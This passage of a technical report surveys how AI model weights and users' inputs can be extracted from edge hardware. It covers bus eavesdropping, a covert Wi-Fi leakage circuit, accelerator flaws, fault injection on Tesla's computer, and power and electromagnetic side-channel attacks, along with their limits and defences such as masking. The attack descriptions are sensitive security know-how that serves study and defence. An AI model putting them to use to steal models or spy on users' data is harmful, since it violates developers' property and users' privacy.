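The copy's architecture differed slightly from the original's because Intel's software rearranges some layers before sending the model. Treff rebuilt only selected small networks. An eavesdropper must be recording when the host loads the model, because only inputs and outputs cross the cable afterwards.

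Larger computers have a similar weak point in PCIe, the connection between the main processor and a plug-in GPU. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to the GPU extracts an entire model from unencrypted PCIe traffic. According to Nayan and colleagues, the stolen models had the same weights as the originals and an equivalent architecture. The method should work for any model, but the recording device's capacity limits it, which would matter more for a language model of several gigabytes.

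These attacks suit robots and industrial computers with separate accelerators. A phone's accelerator is normally part of the main chip, so there is no cable to tap. An eavesdropper would have to tap the connection to the memory chips instead, which is much more delicate.

### A hidden radio leak

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes a malicious circuit built into the customer's device that sends a model's weights out over Wi-Fi, so the thief never has to handle the device.

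Wi-Fi devices send data in short bursts called frames, and each frame opens with a fixed signal that helps the receiver lock on. The circuit makes tiny changes to that signal so that every frame carries one byte of the weights. A normal receiver locks on, discards the opening signal and reads the rest of the frame. An attacker with a modified receiver can collect the hidden bytes, typically from within 30 to 50 metres indoors. In the tests, the changes caused no extra errors in ordinary Wi-Fi traffic, and the circuit added only about 1% to the radio design's logic.

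With the Wi-Fi connection constantly busy, the circuit leaked about 3,105 bytes per second. The smallest model, a digit recogniser of about 61 KB, took 20 seconds to leak. An object detector of 10.5 MB took 56 minutes, and an image classifier of 21.9 MB took just under two hours.

Radio noise corrupts some of the bytes, and most of the larger models were more sensitive to these errors. With a strong signal, one pass gave copies as accurate as the originals. With a weaker signal, the attacker had to collect the weights nine times and choose the most common value for each bit, which takes nearly 18 hours of transmission for the image classifier.

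The attack would be hard to use on a language model. At the same rate, sending 2 GB of weights would take about a week of continuous transmission over a good connection and more than nine weeks over a poor one, and few phones transmit anywhere near that constantly. The attacker also has to know the model's architecture in advance, but that is not a problem when the developer has published the base model.

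The prototype also had no AI accelerator, because the test board was too small to hold one, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They showed that Wi-Fi can carry the weights secretly, but not that a hidden circuit can collect them from a working AI chip. They assume that the accelerator holds the model in its own memory, but the edge computer that Naskar examined had only 4 MB of such memory, less than a fifth of the size of the image classifier.

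Few attackers could attempt this, because it requires the cooperation of the company that designs the chip or the factory that makes it. A model developer has little reason to fear this attack from an ordinary customer, but it is a more realistic worry if the model runs on hardware from a supplier the developer does not trust.

### How much access is enough

Full software control of one's own device is probably enough to copy most models in ordinary apps. Even without that control, anyone could copy a third of the distinct models in Nayan and colleagues' collection straight from the app package.

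A malicious app on someone else's phone normally has much less access, but the accelerator can undermine the operating system's separation between apps. The accelerator reads and writes memory for apps, but it may lack information about which memory belongs to which app. A malicious app can then use the accelerator to do something the app itself has no permission to do, which security researchers call a "confused deputy" attack.

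*Speed Kills*, a paper from May 2026, examined seven accelerators for this flaw, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The attack was feasible on six. The researchers estimate that the flaw affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors have acknowledged the findings.

A flaw like this could give a malicious app access much closer to that of an owner with full software control. The app could then reach a decrypted model in memory, among other things. How much it could read probably varies by accelerator. The 100 million figure is the number of affected devices, not the number of stolen models.

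Even a car's owner usually cannot open the storage of its driving computer. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin got around this on Tesla's Autopilot computer with voltage glitching, a kind of fault injection in which an attacker briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. According to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, the team bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer and spent only a few hundred euros on tools.

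CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the announcement of the team's talk at a hacker conference, says they gained administrator rights, which let them extract any code and user data they wanted from the system. It says they also obtained several cryptographic keys, including a hardware-unique key that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. SoS-VO's *Berlin Researchers Hacked Tesla Autopilot to Unlock 'Elon Mode'* adds that they retrieved a video with GPS coordinates that the car's previous owner had deleted. The announcement does not list model weights among what they took.

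The team later repeated the attack on the next generation of the computer, Hardware 4, and found no new defences against it. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on a single chip, after altering the circuit board. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds for half an hour.

Their slides also describe how Tesla protects the weights. The computer downloads them in encrypted form and decrypts them only in secure memory belonging to the neural processor, so an attacker with only administrator rights should not be able to read them. The weak point is the key, which a supporting processor handles in readable form. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key among the things an attacker can extract, although the chip's root keys seem to be safe. They consider the weights under threat but do not report decrypting any.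 They advise designers to keep keys in dedicated hardware slots, where the chip can use them without placing them in memory that software can read.

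## What power and electromagnetic measurements have revealed

A chip running an AI model does arithmetic with the model's weights, and the amount of electricity this uses depends slightly on the numbers involved. Someone who measures the chip's power use, or the faint electromagnetic signals that its currents give off, can therefore learn something about the weights, even if no program on the device can read them.

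Security researchers have used power and electromagnetic measurements to attack cryptographic keys since the 1990s. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) points out that a key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network may have billions of weights. The survey also distinguishes between attacks on a model's architecture, on its weights and on the inputs that users give it, which news reports tend to confuse.

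### Why power use depends on the data

A chip represents each bit of a number as a high or low voltage on a wire, and raising the voltage takes a little charge. Some simple processors reset their data wires to zero before each new number arrives, so the power needed to load a number rises with its count of 1-bits. Loading 7 (0111 in binary) takes slightly more power than loading 8 (1000). On other chips, the power depends more on how many bits change from one value to the next. Going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits, but going from 8 to 9 (1001) changes just one.

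A single measurement is rarely enough to identify a number, because the difference in signal is tiny, many other circuits are switching at the same time, and several numbers have the same count of 1-bits (7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three). Researchers therefore compare many traces, each recorded while the chip processes a different known input.

Suppose that a chip multiplies a hidden weight by an input, and that the weight must be either 3 or 5. The two guesses lead to different predictions:

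| Known input | Result if the weight is 3 | Result if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 (1001), two 1-bits | 15 (1111), four 1-bits |
| 5 | 15 (1111), four 1-bits | 25 (11001), three 1-bits |

The chip should use more power on the input 5 than on the input 3 if the weight is 3, and less if the weight is 5. Noise can easily reverse the order in any one pair of traces, but it averages out over thousands of traces. The predictions from the correct guess then correlate more strongly with the measured power than those from the wrong guess.

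The comparison is manageable only if the attacker can test one weight, or a few, at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so testing two weights separately takes 512 guesses. If the signal reflects only their combined effect, there are 65,536 combinations to test, and with four weights there are about 4.3 billion. It helps the attacker that chips usually add up a layer's products in small steps, each of which may bring in only one new weight.

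### Architecture

Layers of different kinds and sizes take different amounts of time and produce different patterns of activity, so parts of an architecture can be visible in a trace without statistical analysis. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) saw this on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in sensors and fitness trackers. Each neuron (the part of a layer that calculates one output) appeared as a run of multiplications followed by a differently shaped burst, so the researchers could count the neurons by eye.

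The burst came from the activation function, the last step in calculating an output. The simplest common one replaces negative numbers with zero, and it took an average of 6 microseconds on the 8-bit chip. Another, which turns a set of scores into probabilities, took 814 microseconds. The boundaries between layers were harder to spot, and the researchers needed statistical comparison to find them.

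Hua and colleagues (2018) showed that encrypting a device's memory does not hide the model's architecture either, using an accelerator that kept its data in separate memory chips. Encryption hides the data, but the accelerator still has to send the chips the addresses it reads and writes, and an eavesdropper can record those addresses and their timing. If the accelerator writes a block of data and later reads it back, the block is probably one layer's output being used as the next layer's input. The size of each block limits how large the layers can be.

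Hua's team used this traffic to narrow the possible architectures of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, to 24. They narrowed those of SqueezeNet, a newer network, to nine by assuming that its repeated blocks were identical. When they trained the AlexNet candidates, accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%, and several of the wrong architectures did about as well as the right one.

The traffic also revealed some information about the weights if the accelerator didn't write zeros to memory, because the weights help determine which outputs are zero. However, Batina and colleagues thought the conditions were demanding, because Hua's team had added a circuit to the hardware to observe the traffic and the attack needed the network's original training data.

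Several later attacks used a neural network to recognise architectures from traces, but they fail on architectures that were not among their training examples. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit on the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator for small devices, by identifying one layer at a time. For each layer, the method generates signals for all 5,530 settings the researchers considered possible and looks for the closest match to the unknown model's signal. The settings include the type of layer, the number of neurons, the sizes of the filters that scan an image and the activation function.

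In tests on 18 real models, the method identified an average of 99.91% of the settings correctly and made no mistakes on 14. The models had between 28 and 242 layers and performed tasks such as recognising objects and tracking body positions. One of the few errors was in a network with 308 settings, where the method reported 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. At about three hours per layer, the method would take three and a half days on the smallest model and about a month on the largest.

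The 99.91% figure refers only to layer settings. Kurian and colleagues list the inability to recover weights as a limitation of their attack. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, correctly said at first that the researchers had stolen the model's layer details. But it later said that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", and quoted Kurian as saying that the team had "effectively made a copy".

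Before the copy could give meaningful answers, a thief would still have to train it, which takes suitable data, or find the weights some other way. The 99.91% figure therefore does not measure how often the copy gives the same answer as the original.

The attack also assumes considerable access to the hardware. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink, placed a laboratory probe over the chip and ran their own models on the same equipment for comparison. For networks whose layers do not form a simple chain, they assumed the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into a later one, though a wrong guess did not affect the identification of subsequent layers. But the attacker does not need to see the model's answers or know how the chip works internally.

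### Weights on microcontrollers

*CSI NN* introduced statistical comparison as a way to recover a network's weights. Batina and colleagues developed the method on an 8-bit microcontroller, then moved to a 32-bit Arm chip that could run larger networks. They compared each original network's performance with that of the copy they rebuilt from the signals.

| Network on the Arm chip | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
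|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, for analysing side-channel traces | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, for reading handwritten digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Seven layers, for classifying small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The layer sizes imply about 6,000 weights in the first network and 279,000 in the second. Two networks can have similar accuracy but quite different weights, so similar accuracy alone does not prove that the recovered weights were right. The average weight error in the digit reader, only about 0.0025, is better evidence.

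Such errors are partly deliberate. A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the researchers made the search manageable by accepting less precision. In one case the correct weight was 0.89 and the closest match was 0.890625. An error this small makes almost no difference in a neural network, whereas a cryptographic key must be recovered exactly.

Between 1,000 and 2,000 traces were enough to recover the individual weights tested in simple networks. Recovering weights from the photograph classifier took up to about 50,000, even though they had only 8 bits, because the signal from each multiplication was weaker.

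In their review of earlier attacks, Kurian and colleagues describe *CSI NN*'s weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful and say that it did not recover the constants that each neuron adds to its total. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the three accuracy figures, which all come from that chip. The missing constants could explain some of the small differences between the copies and the originals.

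The experiments used a laboratory oscilloscope and a probe held close to the chip. The attacker had to know the inputs but did not need to choose them. The software had no defences against side-channel attacks, such as mixing random numbers into the calculations. Batina and colleagues opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. They believe a better antenna would make this unnecessary, but they did not test that.

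### Weights on edge GPUs

A GPU does hundreds of calculations at once, while a microcontroller does roughly one, so the signal from any particular weight on a GPU is mixed with the signals from many others. Until 2023, physical measurements of GPUs had revealed models' architectures but not their weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from the GPU in a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for uses such as robots and smart cameras.

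The network in their first version had only two layers, each with five weights and one added constant, for a total of 12 numbers. Recovering them took 15 million traces, collected over 10 days. Part of the difficulty was that NVIDIA's software is closed-source, so the researchers first had to work out how it divides up the calculations.

By the time Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) published *BarraCUDA* at a security conference, they had moved on to EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier that people use in practice. They tested two boards:

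| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |

Even the larger of these totals is less than 1% of EfficientNet-B0's millions of weights. It may also overstate how many the researchers checked individually. Their summary lists 9,564 recovered numbers, but the text describes extracting a kernel, a small group of weights, and shows results for single weights. The network used random weights instead of trained ones, so the experiment could not show a stolen model doing useful work. On the Orin Nano, the researchers stopped after one layer because the next combines four weights in each step, giving the 4.3 billion combinations described earlier.

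The assumptions are stricter than in *CSI NN*. The attacker must already know the architecture, perhaps from an earlier attack, and the inputs. Horváth and colleagues also used a second device of the same kind, on which they could change the weights and see how the signal responded. A buyer could meet that condition by purchasing two units. The equipment was again a close-range probe and a laboratory oscilloscope. The researchers removed the heat sinks and cooled the boards with a fan.

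NVIDIA rated the problem as low severity and told customers to prevent physical access to their systems. That advice, like Microsoft's reliance on physical security, does not help a model developer who distrusts the device's owner.

### Tensor cores and measurements from a distance

Neural networks increasingly run on tensor cores, parts of a GPU built to multiply whole blocks of numbers. *BarraCUDA* targeted only the GPU's general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) reported the first recovery of weights from tensor cores, again on a Jetson Orin Nano.

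*Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, where each layer had 32 filters of nine 8-bit weights. It made better use of each trace than *BarraCUDA* in two ways. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32, and several calculations in a group use the same weight at the same time. *BarraCUDA* modelled the power use of a single calculation, while *Kraken* added up the expected power use of all those that shared the weight. The GPU also reuses each weight later as the filter moves across the image, so *Kraken* combined measurements from several of those moments.

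The size of the improvement is hard to judge. *Kraken* gives two different averages for the group method, 300,000 and 100,000 traces, and contrasts them with the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. But *BarraCUDA* also reported an average of 300,000 on the Orin Nano, and its figure of 3 million was a maximum. *Kraken* ran the GPU almost 50% faster and attacked a more difficult part of it, so even matching the earlier average would be progress. Combining moments helped further, and in one example about 10,000 traces were enough to rank the correct weight first.

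The attacker had to choose the inputs, not just know them. Each tensor core result depended on four weights, so the researchers set three of the four matching inputs to zero, leaving only one weight that affected it. As in the earlier GPU work, they placed a probe close to the exposed chip.

Horvath and colleagues also point out that quantization reveals a little about the weights even without any measurements. Developers commonly choose the step size so that the largest weight in a block gets the largest available whole number. An attacker who knows this can be sure that at least one weight in the block has that value or its negative, but can't tell which weight it is, and so learns fairly little.

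In *Kraken*, researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight language model with about a billion weights, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card in a desktop computer. They left the card intact and used an antenna and a radio receiver instead of a probe. They could still detect a signal that depended on the weights from 100 cm away, through glass.

Detecting such a signal falls far short of copying the model. The researchers tried to find one weight in each of three large tables in the model's first layer, choosing from 5,106 candidate values and assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first for one table, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. A given value would rank in the top twelve by chance only about once in 400 attempts, so the signal is probably real. But the attack identified only one of the three weights outright, and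 the researchers say it is not yet practical.

The 2 million traces recorded by an antenna a metre away came from 4,000 different inputs, each repeated 500 times, and the attacker needs to know what those inputs are. Anyone who can run them all through the model already has considerable access to the machine, so the method is less suited to spying on somebody else's computer than the distance may suggest. Measuring from that distance does let the attacker leave the cooling system in place, which removes the risk of overheating an expensive card.

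Horvath and colleagues had in mind an attack that recovers only the adapter a developer has added to a public model, rather than copying all of Llama. Their experiment targeted the base model's weights, so it did not test this attack directly.

### Users' inputs

Side channels can also expose what a user gives a model, such as a face in front of a camera or a medical scan. This harms the user, not the developer. To get these inputs, an attacker has to measure the user's device while it is in use, rather than a device of their own, and may get only one trace of each image.

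Batina, Bhasin and colleagues reported in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an earlier paper on microcontrollers, that an attacker who already knew the network could recover its input from a single measurement. The principle is the one described above, except that the weights are known and the input is the hidden number. *I Know What You See* (2018) described recovering input images from the power use of an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can rearrange after manufacture.

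*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek et al., 2025) argues that much of this early work had little practical use. Many of the attacks required the network's weights or detailed knowledge of the hardware. Most researchers tested them on small images of handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white. A method that recovers only an object's outline works well on these images but could lose much of the important detail in a colour photograph.

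Liu and colleagues tried to identify what an input image shows, which is easier than recovering the exact image and may be all an attacker needs. They recorded signals from a device while it processed labelled images, then trained a neural network to predict the labels from the signals. The network could identify the category of new inputs on an FPGA board and on a Raspberry Pi 3 B, a cheap hobby computer. The attacker needs the target device, or one like it, to collect training signals, but does not need the weights.

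They also made a first attempt with language models on a Raspberry Pi 5. The signals revealed how many tokens (words and word fragments) the model produced, and different tokens left distinguishable traces. The *Kraken* researchers could also count the tokens that Llama generated on the RTX 4090. Neither experiment came close to recovering the text of a conversation, although the length of an answer can sometimes be revealing.

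Two results from 2026 extend input recovery to specialised AI chips. One involves analog in-memory computing, an energy-saving design in which a chip multiplies numbers by combining electrical charges inside the memory that holds the weights. Previous studies of side channels in such chips relied on simulations. In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) measured a real one, an experimental circuit that holds a grid of 256 by 32 weights.

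The researchers used the circuit to run an image classifier on a brain scan. The circuit processes the image one bit at a time, and its power use rises and falls with the share of 1-bits in the part of the image it is handling. From its power use, the researchers estimated how bright each point was and rebuilt the scan. The similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.68 using one of the circuit's two power supplies and 0.71 using the other. Perfect knowledge of the 1-bits would have given 0.92. The rebuilt images were visibly different from the original but kept its characteristic structures.

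For this, the attacker needs only a connection to the power pins of the packaged chip and some knowledge of how the circuit processes data, not the weights. Taking apart another copy of the chip could provide that knowledge. The published comparison covers a single scan, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other kinds of pictures. But for a medical device, even a recognisable outline could be a serious breach of privacy.

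In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the electromagnetic signals of Google's Edge TPU, the chip studied in *TPUXtract*, while it ran networks with different architectures. They first studied how the signals relate to the images, then used an image-generating neural network to turn new signals back into images. Such a network can fill gaps with plausible detail, so a convincing image may not be accurate. Liu and colleagues had raised a related concern about earlier image-generating attacks, which require the attacker to know beforehand what type of image to expect.

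An attacker with physical access to an Edge TPU may therefore be able to learn the model's architecture and something about the user's inputs. Recovering the weights was not a goal of either paper.

### The results compared

In this table, the last column lists what each attack needed in addition to the measuring equipment.

| Work | Device | What the researchers recovered | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
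| Hua and colleagues | Accelerator with encrypted external memory | Architecture, narrowed to 24 candidates for AlexNet and 9 for SqueezeNet | A view of memory addresses and timing, control of the inputs, the original training data |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | 99.91% of layer settings in 18 models, no weights | Ability to run other models on the same equipment, correct guesses about some connections |
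| Batina and colleagues | 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers | Architecture and approximate weights of small networks | Known inputs, an opened chip, no defences |
| Horváth and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | NVIDIA Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | 9,564 and 316 numbers from the first layers of EfficientNet-B0 | Known architecture and inputs, a second device to study |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, close range | Tensor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | Known architecture, chosen inputs |
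| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, 100 cm | NVIDIA RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B | One weight identified and two narrowed down | Known architecture and inputs, seven neighbouring weights already known |
| Liu and colleagues | FPGA board and Raspberry Pi 3 B | Category of a user's input | The target device or a similar one to practise on |
| Wilhelmstätter and colleagues | Experimental analog in-memory chip | Recognisable version of a brain scan | Access to the power pins, knowledge of how the circuit processes data |
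| Pankner and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Images that the chip was processing | Physical access, earlier study of how signals relate to images |

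## Whether physical measurement can recover a large model

The measurements described so far recovered single weights, first layers or networks small enough for a microcontroller. There was reason to hope that more traces and better equipment would recover larger networks too. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth and colleagues expected deeper layers with 16-bit weights to need no more traces than the first ones. They thought a well-funded company or government could extract all of EfficientNet-B0.

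*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026 by Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, tests that expectation. The team, which includes three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, found the expectation too optimistic, for reasons that have little to do with equipment.

### An attacker with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker far stronger than any real one. The attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and learns exactly how many bits of the running total change each time the chip adds a product to it. It works through the network in order, testing every 16-bit value between about −5 and 5 for each weight with the same kind of statistical comparison as *CSI NN*. If this attacker fails, a real one using the same method will fail too, however good its probe.

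For comparison, the researchers ran the same kind of attack on AES, a standard encryption method. In the table, a copy of a network counts as working if it classifies pictures about as accurately as the original.

| Target | Layers | Secret numbers | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 for a working copy, more than 150,000 for an exact one |
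| VGG-11, a larger image classifier | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 for a working copy |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers and needs at least ten times as many traces. Rakin was sceptical about large models because they have billions of weights. These results suggest that depth is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights, at least for the number of traces needed. Within VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The researchers describe this growth as exponential, although three networks are limited evidence for that.

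The number of weights still affects the computing bill. The unsuccessful attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with several tables of weights. Models that run on phones are smaller but usually still have more layers than ResNet-18.

### Why a network is harder to read than a key

One cause is rounding. The 16-bit numbers in these networks keep only about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a chip keeps exactly three, the input is 2, and the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 0.421 or 0.422.

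| | If the weight is 0.421 | If the weight is 0.422 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times input | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Added to a running total of 0.100 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Added to a running total of 52.3 | 53.142, stored as 53.1 | 53.144, stored as 53.1 |

In the last row, the chip stores the same number for both weights, so even a perfect measurement of that number cannot distinguish them. A different input might, so extra traces help. But a layer may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the running total tends to grow. In the simulation, rounding in the multiplication alone made neighbouring weights indistinguishable for about a quarter of inputs. That share was about half by the second weight in a sum and approached 100% for the last weights in a long sum.

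Ciphers do not have this weakness. They use exact operations on bits and deliberately scramble the result, so a key with one wrong bit gives a very different output.

The other cause is that the data varies less in deeper layers. The attacker identifies a weight by observing its effect on many different numbers. The small image classifier reduces 3,072 colour values, layer by layer, to ten category scores, discarding detail, and many of the numbers in between become zero. A weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on the running total, so no number of traces will reveal it. It doesn't affect the answer either, so a thief who only wants a working copy can ignore it.

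Mistakes can also carry forward from one layer to the next. To test a guess about the third layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs using the weights recovered from the first two layers. If those weights are badly wrong, even the correct guess for the third layer gives wrong predictions.

Small mistakes do much less damage, because the rounding that hides a weight's last digit also tends to erase errors in that digit. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running totals matched the originals again within a few steps.

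Most of these problems don't apply to the first weight in a network. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one such weight from a microcontroller. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. They first had to record 50,000 practice traces with known weights, on the same board that they later attacked. The network had only 67 weights, and they chose the first because it multiplies an input that the attacker controls directly. The result is therefore little evidence about whether an attacker could recover the weights in a network's tenth layer.

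### Adding realistic noise

The simulated signal is the number of bits that change, which is at most 16 for a 16-bit number. The researchers added random errors of different sizes to this count and attacked the 8-layer classifier again. With a typical error of 4 bits, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy, instead of 5,000. With an error of 8 bits they needed about 400,000, and with 16 bits, 800,000 were not enough.

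Real measurements are much noisier. The team adjusted the noise in their simulation until it matched *BarraCUDA*'s results, and estimated a typical error of about 850, more than 50 times the largest possible signal. Averaging reduces this error only with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing it from 850 to 1 would take about 720,000 measurements of the same input.

At that noise level, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 using 12.24 million traces. The attack recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% of the weights it targeted in the second.

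Recording that many traces is feasible. Mohammadi and colleagues report recording 15 million traces in 10 days for *BarraCUDA*. At that rate, 10 million traces take just under a week and 12.24 million take about eight days. But eight days of recording would yield only a third of one layer, and each further layer needs more recording.

The analysis is also slow. Horváth and colleagues needed about six minutes to extract each 16-bit weight after aligning the traces. At that speed, one computer would need more than 11 years for a million weights and almost 23,000 years for a phone model with 2 billion weights. An attacker could split the work among many computers, but would still have to recover the earlier layers before the later ones.

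### Why earlier tests misled

*BarraCUDA* uses random weights, following encryption research, where this makes sense because real keys are random, but trained weights are not random. When Qaiss and colleagues filled their 8-layer classifier with random weights from *BarraCUDA*'s range, the numbers passing through it grew too large for 16 bits by the fourth layer. When they used a common software default for untrained networks, the numbers shrank towards zero. In both versions, the numbers lost nearly all variety in the deeper layers, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

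The deeper layers were also harder to attack with random pixels as inputs than with ordinary photographs. Random pixels produced less varied numbers in those layers, which gave the attacker less information.

In the first two layers, where the published GPU attacks had concentrated, the old tests instead overstated how much an attacker could recover. With random weights, random inputs and *BarraCUDA*'s noise, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the first layer and 76.39% of the second. The attacker always received the correct values of the earlier weights, so mistakes could not carry forward. The figures of 33.9% and 1.74% come from a trained network, realistic pictures and an attacker whose mistakes did carry forward. Because all three conditions changed together, the comparison does not isolate the effect of each.

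The simulation covers only floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. Many models on devices such as phones and cameras use 8-bit whole numbers, and the GPU in the Jetson Orin Nano adds their products into a 32-bit total without rounding. Neighbouring weight values therefore produce different totals whenever the input is not zero. Qaiss and colleagues accept that such models might be easier to attack and leave the question to future work. The loss of variety in deep layers would presumably remain.

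Their results also apply only to guessing weights one at a time. They mention a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic signals only to find out which neurons are active, then calculates the weights. They think extracting a whole model will take new methods, because cleaner signals and more traces are unlikely to be enough.

### Approximate copies

A thief may not need the exact weights. Copies of the 8-layer classifier made from 5,000 traces matched the original's 84.45% accuracy, although many of their weights were slightly wrong. They were also about as useful as an exact replica for making altered pictures that fooled the original.

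With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the sign of all the weights behind one of the ten category scores, so the approximate copy consistently got that category wrong and its accuracy dropped. The researchers could find and correct the fault using a few labelled pictures.

Recovering only the early layers can still help an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept those layers, reset the others and trained them on labelled pictures. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. This supports Rakin's suggestion that partial information could help an attacker train a useful imitation. Partial recovery helps less if the attacker has no suitable training data.

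All of these copies came from noise-free traces, and copying failed even for the 8-layer network when noise was a small fraction of the realistic level. Approximate copying therefore weakens the argument from exactness, but not the arguments from noise and depth.

### Models adapted from a public base

The other reply concerns public models to which a developer has added an adapter. A thief can download the public model and so needs to recover only the adapter, as Horvath and colleagues argue in *Kraken*. Developers often make adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). To adjust a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, for example, LoRA can train two narrow tables, one 2,048 by 8 and the other 8 by 2,048. Multiplying them together gives a full-sized table of changes to add to the original. The two narrow tables hold 32,768 numbers between them, less than 1% of the 4.2 million in the original.

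Recovering only the adapter would take much less computation. It would probably reduce the number of traces by much less, because developers usually add adapters to many layers, and the simulations suggest that depth matters more than the number of weights. Some developers also merge the adapter into the base weights before shipping the model. The adapter's two narrow tables are then no longer on the device, and its changes are spread across the full-sized table.

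Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to test up to roughly 20 trillion combinations for each weight. They consider this manageable with enough computing power, since an adapter has relatively few weights. But their calculation assumes that the attacker can vary one of a layer's inputs while holding most of the others fixed. A language model turns each word fragment into a preset list of numbers, so the attacker cannot adjust those numbers individually. Horvath and colleagues suggest that getting around this might require something as elaborate as laser-induced faults, and they doubt that it would be practical.

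Nobody has yet demonstrated either shortcut on a trained language model. The approximate copies were of image classifiers and were made in simulation. *Kraken*'s test on Llama targeted the public base weights, not an adapter. Rakin's doubts about copying a large model by measurement have held up so far, though the number of weights is only part of what makes it hard.

### Making measurement harder

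Fast chips already have some protection because they do many calculations at once. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) built a circuit whose units multiply the same input by different weights, and measured the whole chip's power use. With eight or more units, 100,000 power traces did not reveal any weights. In a noise-free simulation, the limit for recovering weights was about 15 units. More traces would not help, because the units all respond to the same input and some wrong guesses match their combined signal better than the right one does. A close-range probe that picks up only a few units can avoid this problem.

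Designers can add further protection on purpose. The three main methods come from work on encryption.

Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts. To process a 9, the chip might handle 23 and −14 on one run and −5 and 14 on the next. The parts add up to 9, but each looks random on its own, so the signal from one part reveals nothing about the secret. The attacker has to combine measurements of several parts, which takes many more traces when the signal is noisy. The chip can multiply the parts separately and add the results later. Replacing negative totals with zero is harder, because neither part shows whether the total is negative. *Double Strike* (2026), a paper on attacking lower-overhead defences, says masking can give provable security but its overhead grows quadratically. Doubling the number of parts therefore roughly quadruples the extra work or circuitry.

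Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations on every run. If the chip shuffles nine multiplications, the one the attacker is targeting happens at a given moment only one time in nine. The useful signal is nine times weaker, so the attacker may need up to 81 times as many traces. Horváth and colleagues recommend both masking and shuffling for GPUs but warn that masking slows the model down, which might rule it out for real-time systems.

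Circuits that switch at random can add noise to obscure the signal. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) proposes building them from spare parts of a chip's reconfigurable section, which limits the extra area but still uses power. In theory, doubling the noise means an attacker needs about four times as many traces, so added noise makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

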